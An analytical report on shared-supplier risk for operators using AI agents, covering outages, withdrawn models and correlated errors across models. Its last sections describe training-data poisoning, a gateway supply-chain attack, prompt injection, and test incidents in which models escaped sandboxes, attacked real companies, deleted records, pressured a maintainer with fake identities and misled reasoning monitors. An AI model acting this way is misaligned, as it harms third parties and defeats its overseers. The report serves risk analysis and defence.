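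Anthropic had two disruptions within ten days in November 2026. The first began while Microsoft 365 was still down. McNeal (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude is experiencing a widespread outage, causing elevated errors*, reported on 13 November that errors were affecting the Claude website, the coding tool Claude Code, Claude's connectors to other programs, and the service that other software uses to access the model. Anthropic was already seeing some recovery but warned that errors might return.

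Earlier that week, Claude had a problem with a different cause. A Microsoft outage had broken most requests to its Microsoft 365 connector, which lets the model read a customer's email and documents. Anthropic's model was working normally but could not reach the data it needed. The two problems would have looked much alike to a user, but switching to another company's model would have helped only with the later one. During the Microsoft outage, any model would have needed the same mailboxes.

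Nothing suggests that Microsoft's outage caused Anthropic's errors, and the two may have coincided by chance. Such a coincidence would not be very surprising. If a provider has a noticeable disruption every ten days on average, there is roughly a 10% chance that one will begin on any given day. An operator that can cope with losing either its email or its AI agent should therefore expect to lose both at once occasionally, even if the two have nothing in common.

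The second disruption, on 23 November, lasted 1 hour and 18 minutes. IsAIDownNow, a website that tracks such incidents, rated it as a problem for some users in *Anthropic API problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). Anthropic deployed a fix 18 minutes after its first notice, and the service took another hour to return to normal. The errors affected Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and other Claude models. This weakens Trout and colleagues' argument that having several families of models from each provider limits the damage from a fault. Different models may well make different mistakes, but a customer who switched from one Claude model to another that morning would have encountered the same errors.

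These faults were minor compared with the Microsoft outage, and two incidents are too few to establish a rate. Yet a partial fault can be more serious for an agent than for a person using a chat window, because the person can ask a failed question again, while the agent may need twenty successful requests to finish one task. If 10% of requests fail at random and the agent does not retry, it will finish only about 12% of its tasks (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). With one retry for each failed request, it will finish about 82%. Retries help less in a real incident, because failures tend to cluster, and they add load to a service that is already failing. An agent that stops partway can also leave work unfinished, such as by making only the first of two linked changes to a network.

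Some faults do not appear as errors. In August and early September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's systems made some of Claude's answers worse while the service kept running. According to Anthropic, one bug sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different purpose. It affected under 1% of those requests at first, but a routine change in how the company distributed traffic increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The company needed weeks to work out the causes, partly because its tests did not show the decline that users were describing.

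An availability record for those weeks would have shown no problem, and control-room staff could easily have kept trusting an agent whose advice had become slightly worse. The effect on customers depended on where they bought the model. On Amazon's cloud, which sells Claude separately, the routing bug affected at most 0.18% of requests for the same model. The weights were the same, so the difference came from the service that ran them.

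### When a provider or a government withdraws a model

An operator can also lose access to a model because someone decides to withdraw it. Nothing is broken, so there is no repair to wait for. The damage depends mainly on how much notice customers get.

Operators ordinarily lose access to a model because its provider retires it. Providers do this regularly to free up computers for newer models. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4.5, then only a few weeks old, from its API, and it did so three months later. Three months may be too little for an operator whose agent is built into its control room, though it is plenty for a company that uses a model to summarise documents. Even DoorDash thought it could need up to six months to replace one embedded model.

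Suppliers sometimes withdraw models without notice. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed several older models from ChatGPT the same day. It soon brought GPT-4o back for paying users because so many complained. Companies that used the older models through their own software kept access, so few operators would have noticed. A few dozen utilities that relied on a little-used model could not count on a similar reversal, since this one depended on millions of users objecting.

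A provider can also cut off one customer. In June 2025 the coding company Windsurf said that Anthropic had withdrawn most of its direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and an Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. That reasoning makes commercial sense, but Windsurf's customers lost part of a product they had bought because of a dispute they had no part in. If a vendor of alarm software fell out with its model provider in the same way, all the grid companies using the software would lose their agents at the same time, and few would have an enforceable contract with the provider.

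Governments can do this on a much larger scale. In February 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the military use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Some agencies, including the Defense Department, had six months to phase them out. The defence secretary also labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened military contractors' use of the models. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge temporarily blocked the measures.

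An order like this is a common cause in the strict sense, since one decision affects every organisation it covers, however reliable the model is. Six months' notice could make it easier to handle than an outage, because organisations have time for an orderly change. But a ban may be permanent, and an organisation that cannot predict how a court will rule has to choose between paying for a replacement it may not need and risking a gap in service. A second supplier in the same country may be exposed to action by the same government. Even an operator running its own copy of an open-weight model would have to switch it off if a government banned the model.

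### How far the damage reached

The Microsoft outage affected customers in 74 countries. Britain's National Health Service had no email or Teams all day. Constantin and ABC News together describe a failure that spread across more industries and borders than a fault in one company's own systems could. The outage is about as clear an example of common-cause failure in a shared supplier's service as one could find, and together with the other three it provides the best support for the third premise.

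The outages give less support to the fourth premise, that operators cannot cope. Much of what customers lost was communication and office work, and some of it was only delayed. Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026) reports that Microsoft found no permanently lost business email, although some messages to consumer mailboxes inactive for more than 30 days expired. CrowdStrike's update came closer to stopping essential services, because it took down some emergency-call systems and forced hospitals to postpone treatment. None of the four outages began with a mistake by an AI agent. The best-documented case of an agent interrupting a live system is still the Kiro incident, which affected a single service in one region.

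An outage can also weaken protections that people do not associate with the lost service. According to Slashdot, Microsoft's tool for deleting malicious emails after delivery slowed down during the outage because it could not get current information about threats. Some users who clicked on a link also saw an option to skip the usual safety check. Many organisations were therefore slightly less protected at the same time, which a prepared attacker could have exploited. Microsoft's first notice came about 20 minutes after the widespread disruption began, so customers initially had to work out for themselves what was happening.

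The worst reported injuries happened at a hotel at the Phantasialand theme park near Cologne, where a faulty dosing system put far too much chlorine into a swimming pool on 13 November. Sharma (2026), in *Last week's Microsoft Outlook outage turned a hotel pool fault*, citing the German broadcaster WDR, reports that the pool's safety system emailed a warning that staff never received because of the outage. Fifteen guests were hurt, and four of them went to hospital, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Microsoft’s Mega Outage Reportedly Caused 15 Hotel Guests to Be Poisoned*.

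Microsoft's software had no control over the chlorine, and if the dosing system had worked, nobody would have noticed the missing email. The hotel's arrangement was unsafe because its guests' only protection from a fault was a single message sent over a service designed for office correspondence. An agent that sorts alarms in a control room could end up in a similar position, even with no authority to operate equipment. If staff come to rely on it to flag urgent alarms, its failure could do great harm when something else has already gone wrong, though little on a quiet day.

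## Errors that different models share

A second provider protects an operator from an outage at the first, but it may help less when the first model gives bad advice. If the two models err on different cases, comparing their answers will expose most mistakes. But both may get the same kind of case wrong. Their answers then agree, and staff have more confidence in the bad advice than if they had asked only one model.

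### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s. Some designers of critical systems had several teams write the same program separately and compared the outputs while the system ran. Swedish railways used two programs to control signals, which turned red if the programs disagreed. The method relies on the programs failing on different inputs. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, a majority vote fails on about three inputs in a million.

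Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from a single specification for an anti-missile system. Each program had to read simulated radar data, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases. The sets differed so that the tests would not filter out mistakes the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

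The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of cases. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 of the million cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This happened on 1,255 cases, including two on which eight programs failed. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed by then all involved programs from both universities, so the students' shared classes don't explain the result. One such fault was in a test for whether three points lie on a straight line. When they do, the angle at one of the points can be either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer had allowed for only one of these.

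Knight and Leveson concluded that separately written programs might still improve reliability, but by less than they would if their failures were independent. Supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the initial test. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Of the 158 pairs in which the programs came from different agent systems and both failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs made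 the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still reduced failures. Single programs failed on an average of 387 cases, while groups of three that took a majority vote failed on 131. But one program, with 10,469 failures, accounted for more than half of all the failures, and without it the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting was therefore much better at correcting faults peculiar to one program than faults that many programs shared.

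### How often models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same pattern in the answers of more than 350 models. Most of the data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice exam questions. On one, Stanford's Helm, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices would have matched 33% of the time. On the other leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the models' wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

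Having the same developer explained little of this agreement. After allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than two from different companies, but only by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the other leaderboard. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3, gave the same answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public information linking the two models. They may share a hidden origin, like that of Cursor's model, which a buyer comparing company names would have missed.

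More accurate models also had more similar errors. Two very accurate models can have highly correlated errors and still rarely be wrong together, because each is rarely wrong at all. Some of the similarity may also come from mistakes in the answer key, since two good models will both be marked wrong when the key is wrong.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, studied forecasts instead of exams. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, estimated the probability of "yes" for 568 questions about events whose outcomes were already known. Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The correlations between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Spiro concluded that the three models work like a single oracle with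 some noise.

That conclusion is too strong because both models' errors are measured against the same outcome. Two forecasters who never read the questions, one always answering 40% and the other always answering 60%, would both be too low whenever the event happens and too high whenever it doesn't. Their errors would have a correlation of exactly 1, even though neither has any view about the questions. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common bias.

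### What a different company adds

Suppose two models check claims, and the first wrongly accepts a fraction p₁ of false claims and the second a fraction p₂. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the fraction that both accept as

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where r is the correlation between their errors. The first term is what independence predicts, and the second is the extra overlap. If each model accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 1%. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 4.2%.

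Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families. To compare families, they used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. In the example above, that would reduce the share of false claims that both models accept from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving both models' error rates while leaving the correlation at 0.36 would instead reduce that share to 2.0%.

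In the actual tests, using models from different families helped even less. Both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when the models came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another type of classifier, mixed-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. Individual pairs varied much more, from 0.5% to 29%, so operators would learn more from testing a particular pair on their own cases than from checking who made the models.

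*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of five models selected for diversity with other groups of similar ability. The diverse groups gave the same wrong answer slightly less often, but the difference could have been due to chance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about AI-written software, cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as would be expected if their errors were independent. The paper also argues that different vendor names are weak evidence that models are independent, because vendors train on overlapping public text, sometimes build on the same base models and judge their work by the same tests.

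### The all-wrong rate

Suppose an operator has three models check every switching plan, and each is wrong on 10% of them. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.1% of plans (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Each additional independent checker would cut this figure by a factor of ten.

A group's all-wrong rate is the share of questions that every model in the group answers wrongly. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, explains that this rate limits how accurate a combination of models can be. A router sends each question to the model it predicts will do best, and a vote picks the most common answer. Both can only return an answer that at least one model gave, so their accuracy cannot exceed one minus the all-wrong rate. This limit does not apply to a system that can get an answer from another source, such as a grid simulation or an engineer.

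Chen first tested 15 models from nine families. All 15 were wrong on 16 of 480 questions from a mix of standard tests and on 6 of 200 from a harder one, about 3% of each. If an operator had used only three of these models, all three would still have been wrong on those questions, and possibly on others. In a larger pool of 67 models from 21 providers, every model failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. With so few shared failures, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%. Some of the 17 may also be grading errors, since Chen had to regrade all the answers after finding that the first grading program misread long ones.

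Simple voting among models tends to be right much less often than at least one of the models is. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, so they often outvoted the models that were right.

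Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. Kohli also estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

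k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with similarly correlated errors could not raise that figure above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

| Test | Source | Models | All-wrong rate | Ceiling | Best single model | Majority vote |
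|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law | *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 15 | 1.6% | 98.4% | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| Relations between sentences | Kohli | 9 | 5.1% | 94.9% | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Competition mathematics | Chen | 67 | 5.2% | 94.8% | 83.6% | – |
| Competitive programming | Chen | 18 | 7.9% | 92.1% | 82.5% | – |
| Multiple-choice science | Chen | 52 | 0% | 100% | 84.6% | – |

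Researchers more often report the average correlation between pairs of models, but that average does not determine how often three or more models are all wrong together. Suppose that each of the three checkers is wrong on 10 of 100 plans and that any two of them are both wrong on four. The correlation between any two is then 0.33. All three checkers fail together on four plans if every pair shares errors on the same four, but on none if each pair shares errors on a different four.

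| | Every pair fails on the same four plans | Each pair fails on a different four |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between any two checkers | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Plans on which all three are wrong | 4 | 0 |
| Plans on which a majority is wrong | 4 | 12 |

An operator that acts only when all three checkers agree would much prefer the second arrangement. But the majority vote in that arrangement is wrong more often than any single checker, so an operator that follows the majority would prefer the first.

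In practice, estimates based on pairwise correlations seem to understate the risk that all models fail together. Chen used a standard statistical model to predict the all-wrong rate on the mathematics problems from these correlations. It predicted 2.1%, and the actual rate was about 2.5 times as high. The gap was absent for two models and grew as Chen added more. A small set of problems that every model gets wrong would produce this pattern. Such problems act as a common cause of failure, and adding models cannot reduce the all-wrong rate below their share of the total.

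### Hard questions and the baseline objection

Unrelated models can still fail together because some tasks are hard for all of them. Suppose that 20% of switching plans are hard, and that each of the three checkers has a 50% chance of being wrong about a hard plan but is always right about an easy one. Each checker is then wrong on 10% of plans overall, as before. If their errors on the hard plans are independent, all three will be wrong on 0.2 × 0.5³, or 2.5%, of plans. That is 25 times the 0.1% expected if their errors were independent across all plans.

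Jo, Garg and Raghavan raised this objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (February 2026). It carries weight partly because Garg co-wrote the 2025 study of 350 models and Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 paper on algorithmic monoculture in hiring. They argue that agreement can be judged "too much" only against a baseline for how much to expect. They reanalysed the data from both leaderboards with a method from educational testing that estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question. Once they allowed for difficulty, the excess correlation between models shrank sharply, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

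They also explain that this is inconclusive because their method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that all the models get wrong through a shared misconception looks hard. They found that OpenAI's models appeared correlated only when the analysis included models from other companies. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. Some clustering by developer and model family remained in the Hugging Face leaderboard data, and they concluded that those data showed some real monoculture.

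Kohli's study avoids part of this problem by measuring difficulty by how much people disagreed. This measure explained only 7% to 14% of the shortfall in the panel's accuracy on the main dataset, so many of the shared errors were on questions that people did not find especially hard. However, a question can be hard for language models for reasons unrelated to a shared origin, which weakens the evidence that a shared origin caused these errors.

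The objection does not affect the all-wrong rate, which is a count and needs no baseline. It also does not affect the finding that a vote can do worse than the best single model. If three checkers approve an unsafe plan, the operator is equally exposed whether the checkers share training data or the plan was difficult to assess. Knight and Leveson wrote of their own programs that in operation "it does not matter why programs fail on the same input". Claims about causes are less certain. The studies do not establish that models from different companies are in effect one model, or that greater variety among them would remove most joint failures.

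An operator's choice of remedy should depend on why the models share an error. An engineer may easily catch a misconception that only language models share, but may do no better than the models on a plan that is hard for everyone. Models may also share an error because none of them had the relevant information. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, prove that adding models cannot in general make up for cases missing from a shared training set. Suppose that one kind of grid fault accounts for one record in 10,000 and that developers train several models on the same 10,000 randomly chosen records. There is a 37% chance that the fault never appears in those records, in which case every model may fail on it, even if their designs differ. Reducing that chance to 1% would take about 4.6 times as much data.

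### When agents agree with one another

Operators may use a second agent to check the first, so it matters what agreement between agents implies. Suppose that 10% of an agent's proposals are unsafe, and that two checkers each approve every safe proposal and 10% of the unsafe ones. The formula from Gorbett and colleagues gives the chance that a proposal approved by both checkers is unsafe.

| Relationship between the two checkers | Approved proposals that are unsafe |
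|---|---|
| Independent errors | About 1 in 900 |
| Correlation of 0.26 | About 1 in 270 |
| Correlation of 0.36 | About 1 in 210 |
| The second always copies the first | About 1 in 91 |

The last figure is the same as for one checker alone. Staff who assume the checkers' errors are independent would then think the approved proposals are about ten times safer than they are. Kohli found a similar gap in practice. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed.

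*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) distinguishes two routes to a false consensus. Agents with a shared blind spot can reach the same wrong answer without communicating, and agents that do communicate can persuade one another of a wrong answer. Suppose an alarm agent suggests, on thin evidence, that a voltage reading is wrong because of a faulty sensor. A second agent agrees, partly because language models tend to agree with what they are told. A third treats their agreement as further evidence. The control room then receives a conclusion that three agents support, although none had good grounds for it.

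Having the agents answer before they see one another's answers would stop them from conforming, but it would not correct a blind spot they share. Debate may not solve either problem. Reid and colleagues cite work by Estornell and Liu in which debates between similar models could settle on the majority view even when it rested on a shared misconception.

Agents can also appear to agree while meaning different things. In an invented example from Reid and colleagues, an agent managing a blackout reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail. The agent responsible for public announcements takes this to mean the substation is repaired, and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand causes a second blackout.

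Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* says that systemic failure "presents as successful corroboration". This makes it hard for staff to detect, because three approvals look the same on a screen whether or not they are sound.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test for shared errors that works even when nobody knows the right answer. They present two models with a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer "yes", the test exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the dataset. It cannot detect a shared error when both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it reveals less about the remaining errors of models that are better at avoiding contradictions.

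### How far the results apply to control rooms

None of these studies tested models on running a power grid or a telephone network. Their tasks were exam questions, forecasts, job applications, legal questions, sentence comparisons and programming. Of these, the anti-missile program is the closest to critical infrastructure, but it is small and has a fixed specification, whereas control-room staff often have to work out what the problem is. The tests of Argonne's grid assistant, GridMind, are closer to control-room work, but they used only standard grid models.

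The rate at which all models are wrong could be lower in a control room than in these studies. GridMind uses established engineering software for its calculations, so a model's arithmetic mistakes matter less, and a simulation can rule out some bad plans regardless of how the models rate them.

One of Chen's experiments suggests that it could instead be higher. Chen put the same 79 science questions to models with and without a list of possible answers. With the list, at least one model got each question right. Without it, all the models failed on 10 questions. In a large group, at least one model will often pick the right option by luck, but this is much less likely when the models have to produce the answer themselves. Most control-room problems come without a list of answers. They may also involve rare faults or local equipment that barely appears in public training data.

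An operator could use its own past incidents to estimate roughly how often its models are all wrong on the same case. If two models never fail together on 300 test cases, the operator can be about 95% confident that their joint failure rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million cases without a joint failure. At NASA, Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that when failures must be extremely rare, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

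## Attacks and misbehaviour through a shared model

An operator that tests its models on past incidents can estimate how often they fail together by accident. It learns much less about failures caused by an attack, because an attacker can choose the case, the day and the victims. Anyone can also buy access to most leading models, so an attacker who wants to mislead twenty operators that use the same model can practise on it privately until the deception works.

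The main routes for an attack are the provider's systems and updates, the model's training data, the gateway software, and the documents and messages that agents read. A shared model can also cause harm without being attacked, because its tendencies are present wherever it runs.

### The provider's systems and updates

An attacker can reach every customer of a model provider by breaking into the provider's systems and changing something it distributes, such as the model weights, the software that runs them or a connector. The change must also get past the provider's checks. This is difficult, but intruders did the equivalent with conventional software in 2020.

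SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their computer networks. Intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, broke into the system that assembles Orion from its source code. They inserted a back door during assembly, so it did not appear in the code SolarWinds' programmers had written. SolarWinds then signed the finished update as genuine and began distributing it in March 2020. The back door stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, so a short trial would not have revealed it. The security firm FireEye discovered it only in December, while investigating a break-in to its own network.

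Up to 18,000 customers installed the update, including about a quarter of the roughly 1,500 electric utilities that shared information with NERC, the grid standards body. But the White House counted only nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the intruders went on to exploit. Each further intrusion took skilled work and raised the risk of discovery. Those constraints may be weakening, since AI agents can now pursue an attack for many hours without help.

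The victims had followed the standard advice to install updates promptly and check that the supplier had signed them. Customers who were slow to update were safer in this case, but customers of a hosted model often can't delay updates.

A poisoned model would be harder to inspect than poisoned software. Analysts could read the code of Orion's back door once they knew where to look, but nobody can reliably find a hidden behaviour by inspecting billions of weights. Unlike that back door, however, weights can't open a network connection by themselves.

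### Poisoned training data

Developers train models partly on public web pages, which almost anyone can write, so an attacker can plant documents there without breaking into anything. But the documents must get through the developer's filtering and teach the model to respond in a particular way to a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The attacker must later get that trigger into something an operator's agent reads.

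Poisoning a larger model does not seem to take more planted documents, even though they make up a smaller share of its training text. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes, the largest on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. At every size, 250 planted documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared, while 100 did not work reliably. For the largest model, the 250 documents were about 0.00016% of the training text. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that ran the study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, says the work suggests that poisoning may be easier than people had believed.

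Like any fault in the weights, a back door of this kind would be in every copy of the model, including self-hosted ones. It could also get into several providers' models, because providers collect much of the same public text. Using a second provider therefore protects less against poisoned data than against a break-in at the first provider.

The study falls far short of demonstrating an attack on a control room. Its largest model had 13 billion weights, far fewer than today's leading models are thought to have, and gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant. Making a model recommend one unsafe switching action at one substation, while it behaves normally everywhere else, could take many more documents. Staff would also notice gibberish at once, so the attack would affect them much like an outage, though an attacker could time it to coincide with a storm.

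### The LiteLLM compromise

Gateway software is an easier target than a model provider, because a small team may maintain a library that thousands of companies use. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets a program send requests to many providers' models in one format. To reach its users, attackers needed only the ability to publish a new version under LiteLLM's name, and did not have to break into any provider or tamper with any model.

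The attackers reached LiteLLM through another shared dependency. LiteLLM's release process ran Trivy, a program that companies use to scan software for security flaws, and attackers had already compromised it. An advisory on Openwall (2026), a site that hosts security mailing lists, explains that this exposed a token for publishing LiteLLM. Coopersmith (2026) noted in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added* that the attackers appeared to have used Trivy to reach other packages too.

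On 24 March 2026 the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public repository where most Python programmers get their software. The code stole credentials and installed a back door. It could also spread through a company's server clusters, according to *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) by FutureSearch, the company that first reported the problem to PyPI.

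Credential theft from a gateway is particularly serious because an operator that uses two model providers, in case it loses one, may keep the access keys for both there. The gateway also handles every request and answer, so an attacker who controlled it could in principle alter advice from either model before it reached the control room.

Several things, including luck, limited the damage. PyPI blocked the malicious versions the same day. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged version were not affected because it installed only component versions fixed in advance, according to the maintainers' summary in *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a notice from the Turkish university METU. A mistake made the malware start copies of itself until it crashed a computer at FutureSearch, which is how the company found it, according to the security firm Integrity360. A more careful attacker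 might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

Accounts differ on how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM's maintainers say it was about 40 minutes. According to Integrity360's timeline, FutureSearch discovered the problem 69 minutes after the first version appeared, and PyPI blocked downloads almost three hours after it appeared. Either period was long enough to affect companies whose systems install new versions automatically.

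The attackers also disrupted public discussion of the problem. FutureSearch reported that hundreds of bots had flooded the discussion and that the project owner's account had closed it as "not planned". To users who checked the page, the owner would have appeared to have dismissed the warning. The real maintainers later checked the previous 20 versions, found no sign of tampering and suspended new releases. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they published a clean version on 30 March using a rebuilt release process.

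### Instructions hidden in what agents read

Agents read manuals, emails, work orders and web pages. A language model receives this material and its operator's instructions as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in the material, which is called prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need access to the provider or the gateway, only a way to put text where an agent will read it. The attack succeeds only if the text makes the agent do something harmful that its permissions allow.

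An attack emailed to one company will usually affect only that company. But if the twenty operators' agents all read the same equipment maker's bulletins or the same public weather notices, a single altered document could reach all of them, and the attacker could have tested it beforehand on the model the agents share.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a public contest in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to manipulate 22 AI agents. They succeeded more than 60,000 times, or about once in 30 attempts. Nearly all the agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks often worked on several models, and larger or more capable models were not much safer. Newer models may resist these particular attacks, but the results suggest that changing provider may do little to stop a malicious instruction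 that already works.

Differences in operators' tools and procedures limit the spread, because an instruction that names one company's work-order system may not work on another company's agent. Limits on agents' permissions also reduce the spread.

Providers can sometimes fix a weakness for everyone. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, that could have let an email with hidden instructions make the assistant leak a company's internal data without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers were affected.

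### Break-ins without an outside attacker

In 2026 several models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests, although no outsider had tampered with the models. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test records. It disclosed three incidents on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and a fourth in September.

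All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Each model had to find a piece of hidden data on a fictional company's computers and was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The partner's error therefore affected tests of four different models, which makes it a small common-cause failure.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI to get its fictional target to install it. Fifteen outside computers installed it instead. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One computer leaked credentials, which the model used to enter that company's live database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into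 outside accounts but stopped after identifying them as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that everything they reached was part of a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September and now attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuing a task and to biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue.

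One experiment supports the first part of this explanation. Anthropic took each tool result Mythos 5 had received during the incident and showed it on its own to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion after only 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise the real internet, but rarely did so while it had a task to finish.

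Biased reasoning can also mislead the monitors that oversee a model. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that review a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. An operator that uses one language model to supervise another should therefore have it check the agent's actions as well as its stated reasons.

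Meta and Google have confirmed similar events. CNN reported Meta's in August 2026 (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and The Indian Express reported Google's in September (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*). By then, models from four competing developers had entered outside systems during tests, so switching provider would not necessarily remove the tendency. But these were all security tests, in which breaking into computers was often the assigned task, so they are weak evidence of how models behave in other work.

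### The British incident and its replay

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident between 25 and 28 July, during tests in which it had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, as was then normal. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, a count that also appears in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

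In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. It also planted hidden instructions for other AI systems to read, so the agent itself became a source of prompt injection. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, called the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet and missing safeguards. Those conditions help explain how the incident became possible, but not why the model continued despite good evidence that the maintainer was a real person. AISI investigated that question in October.

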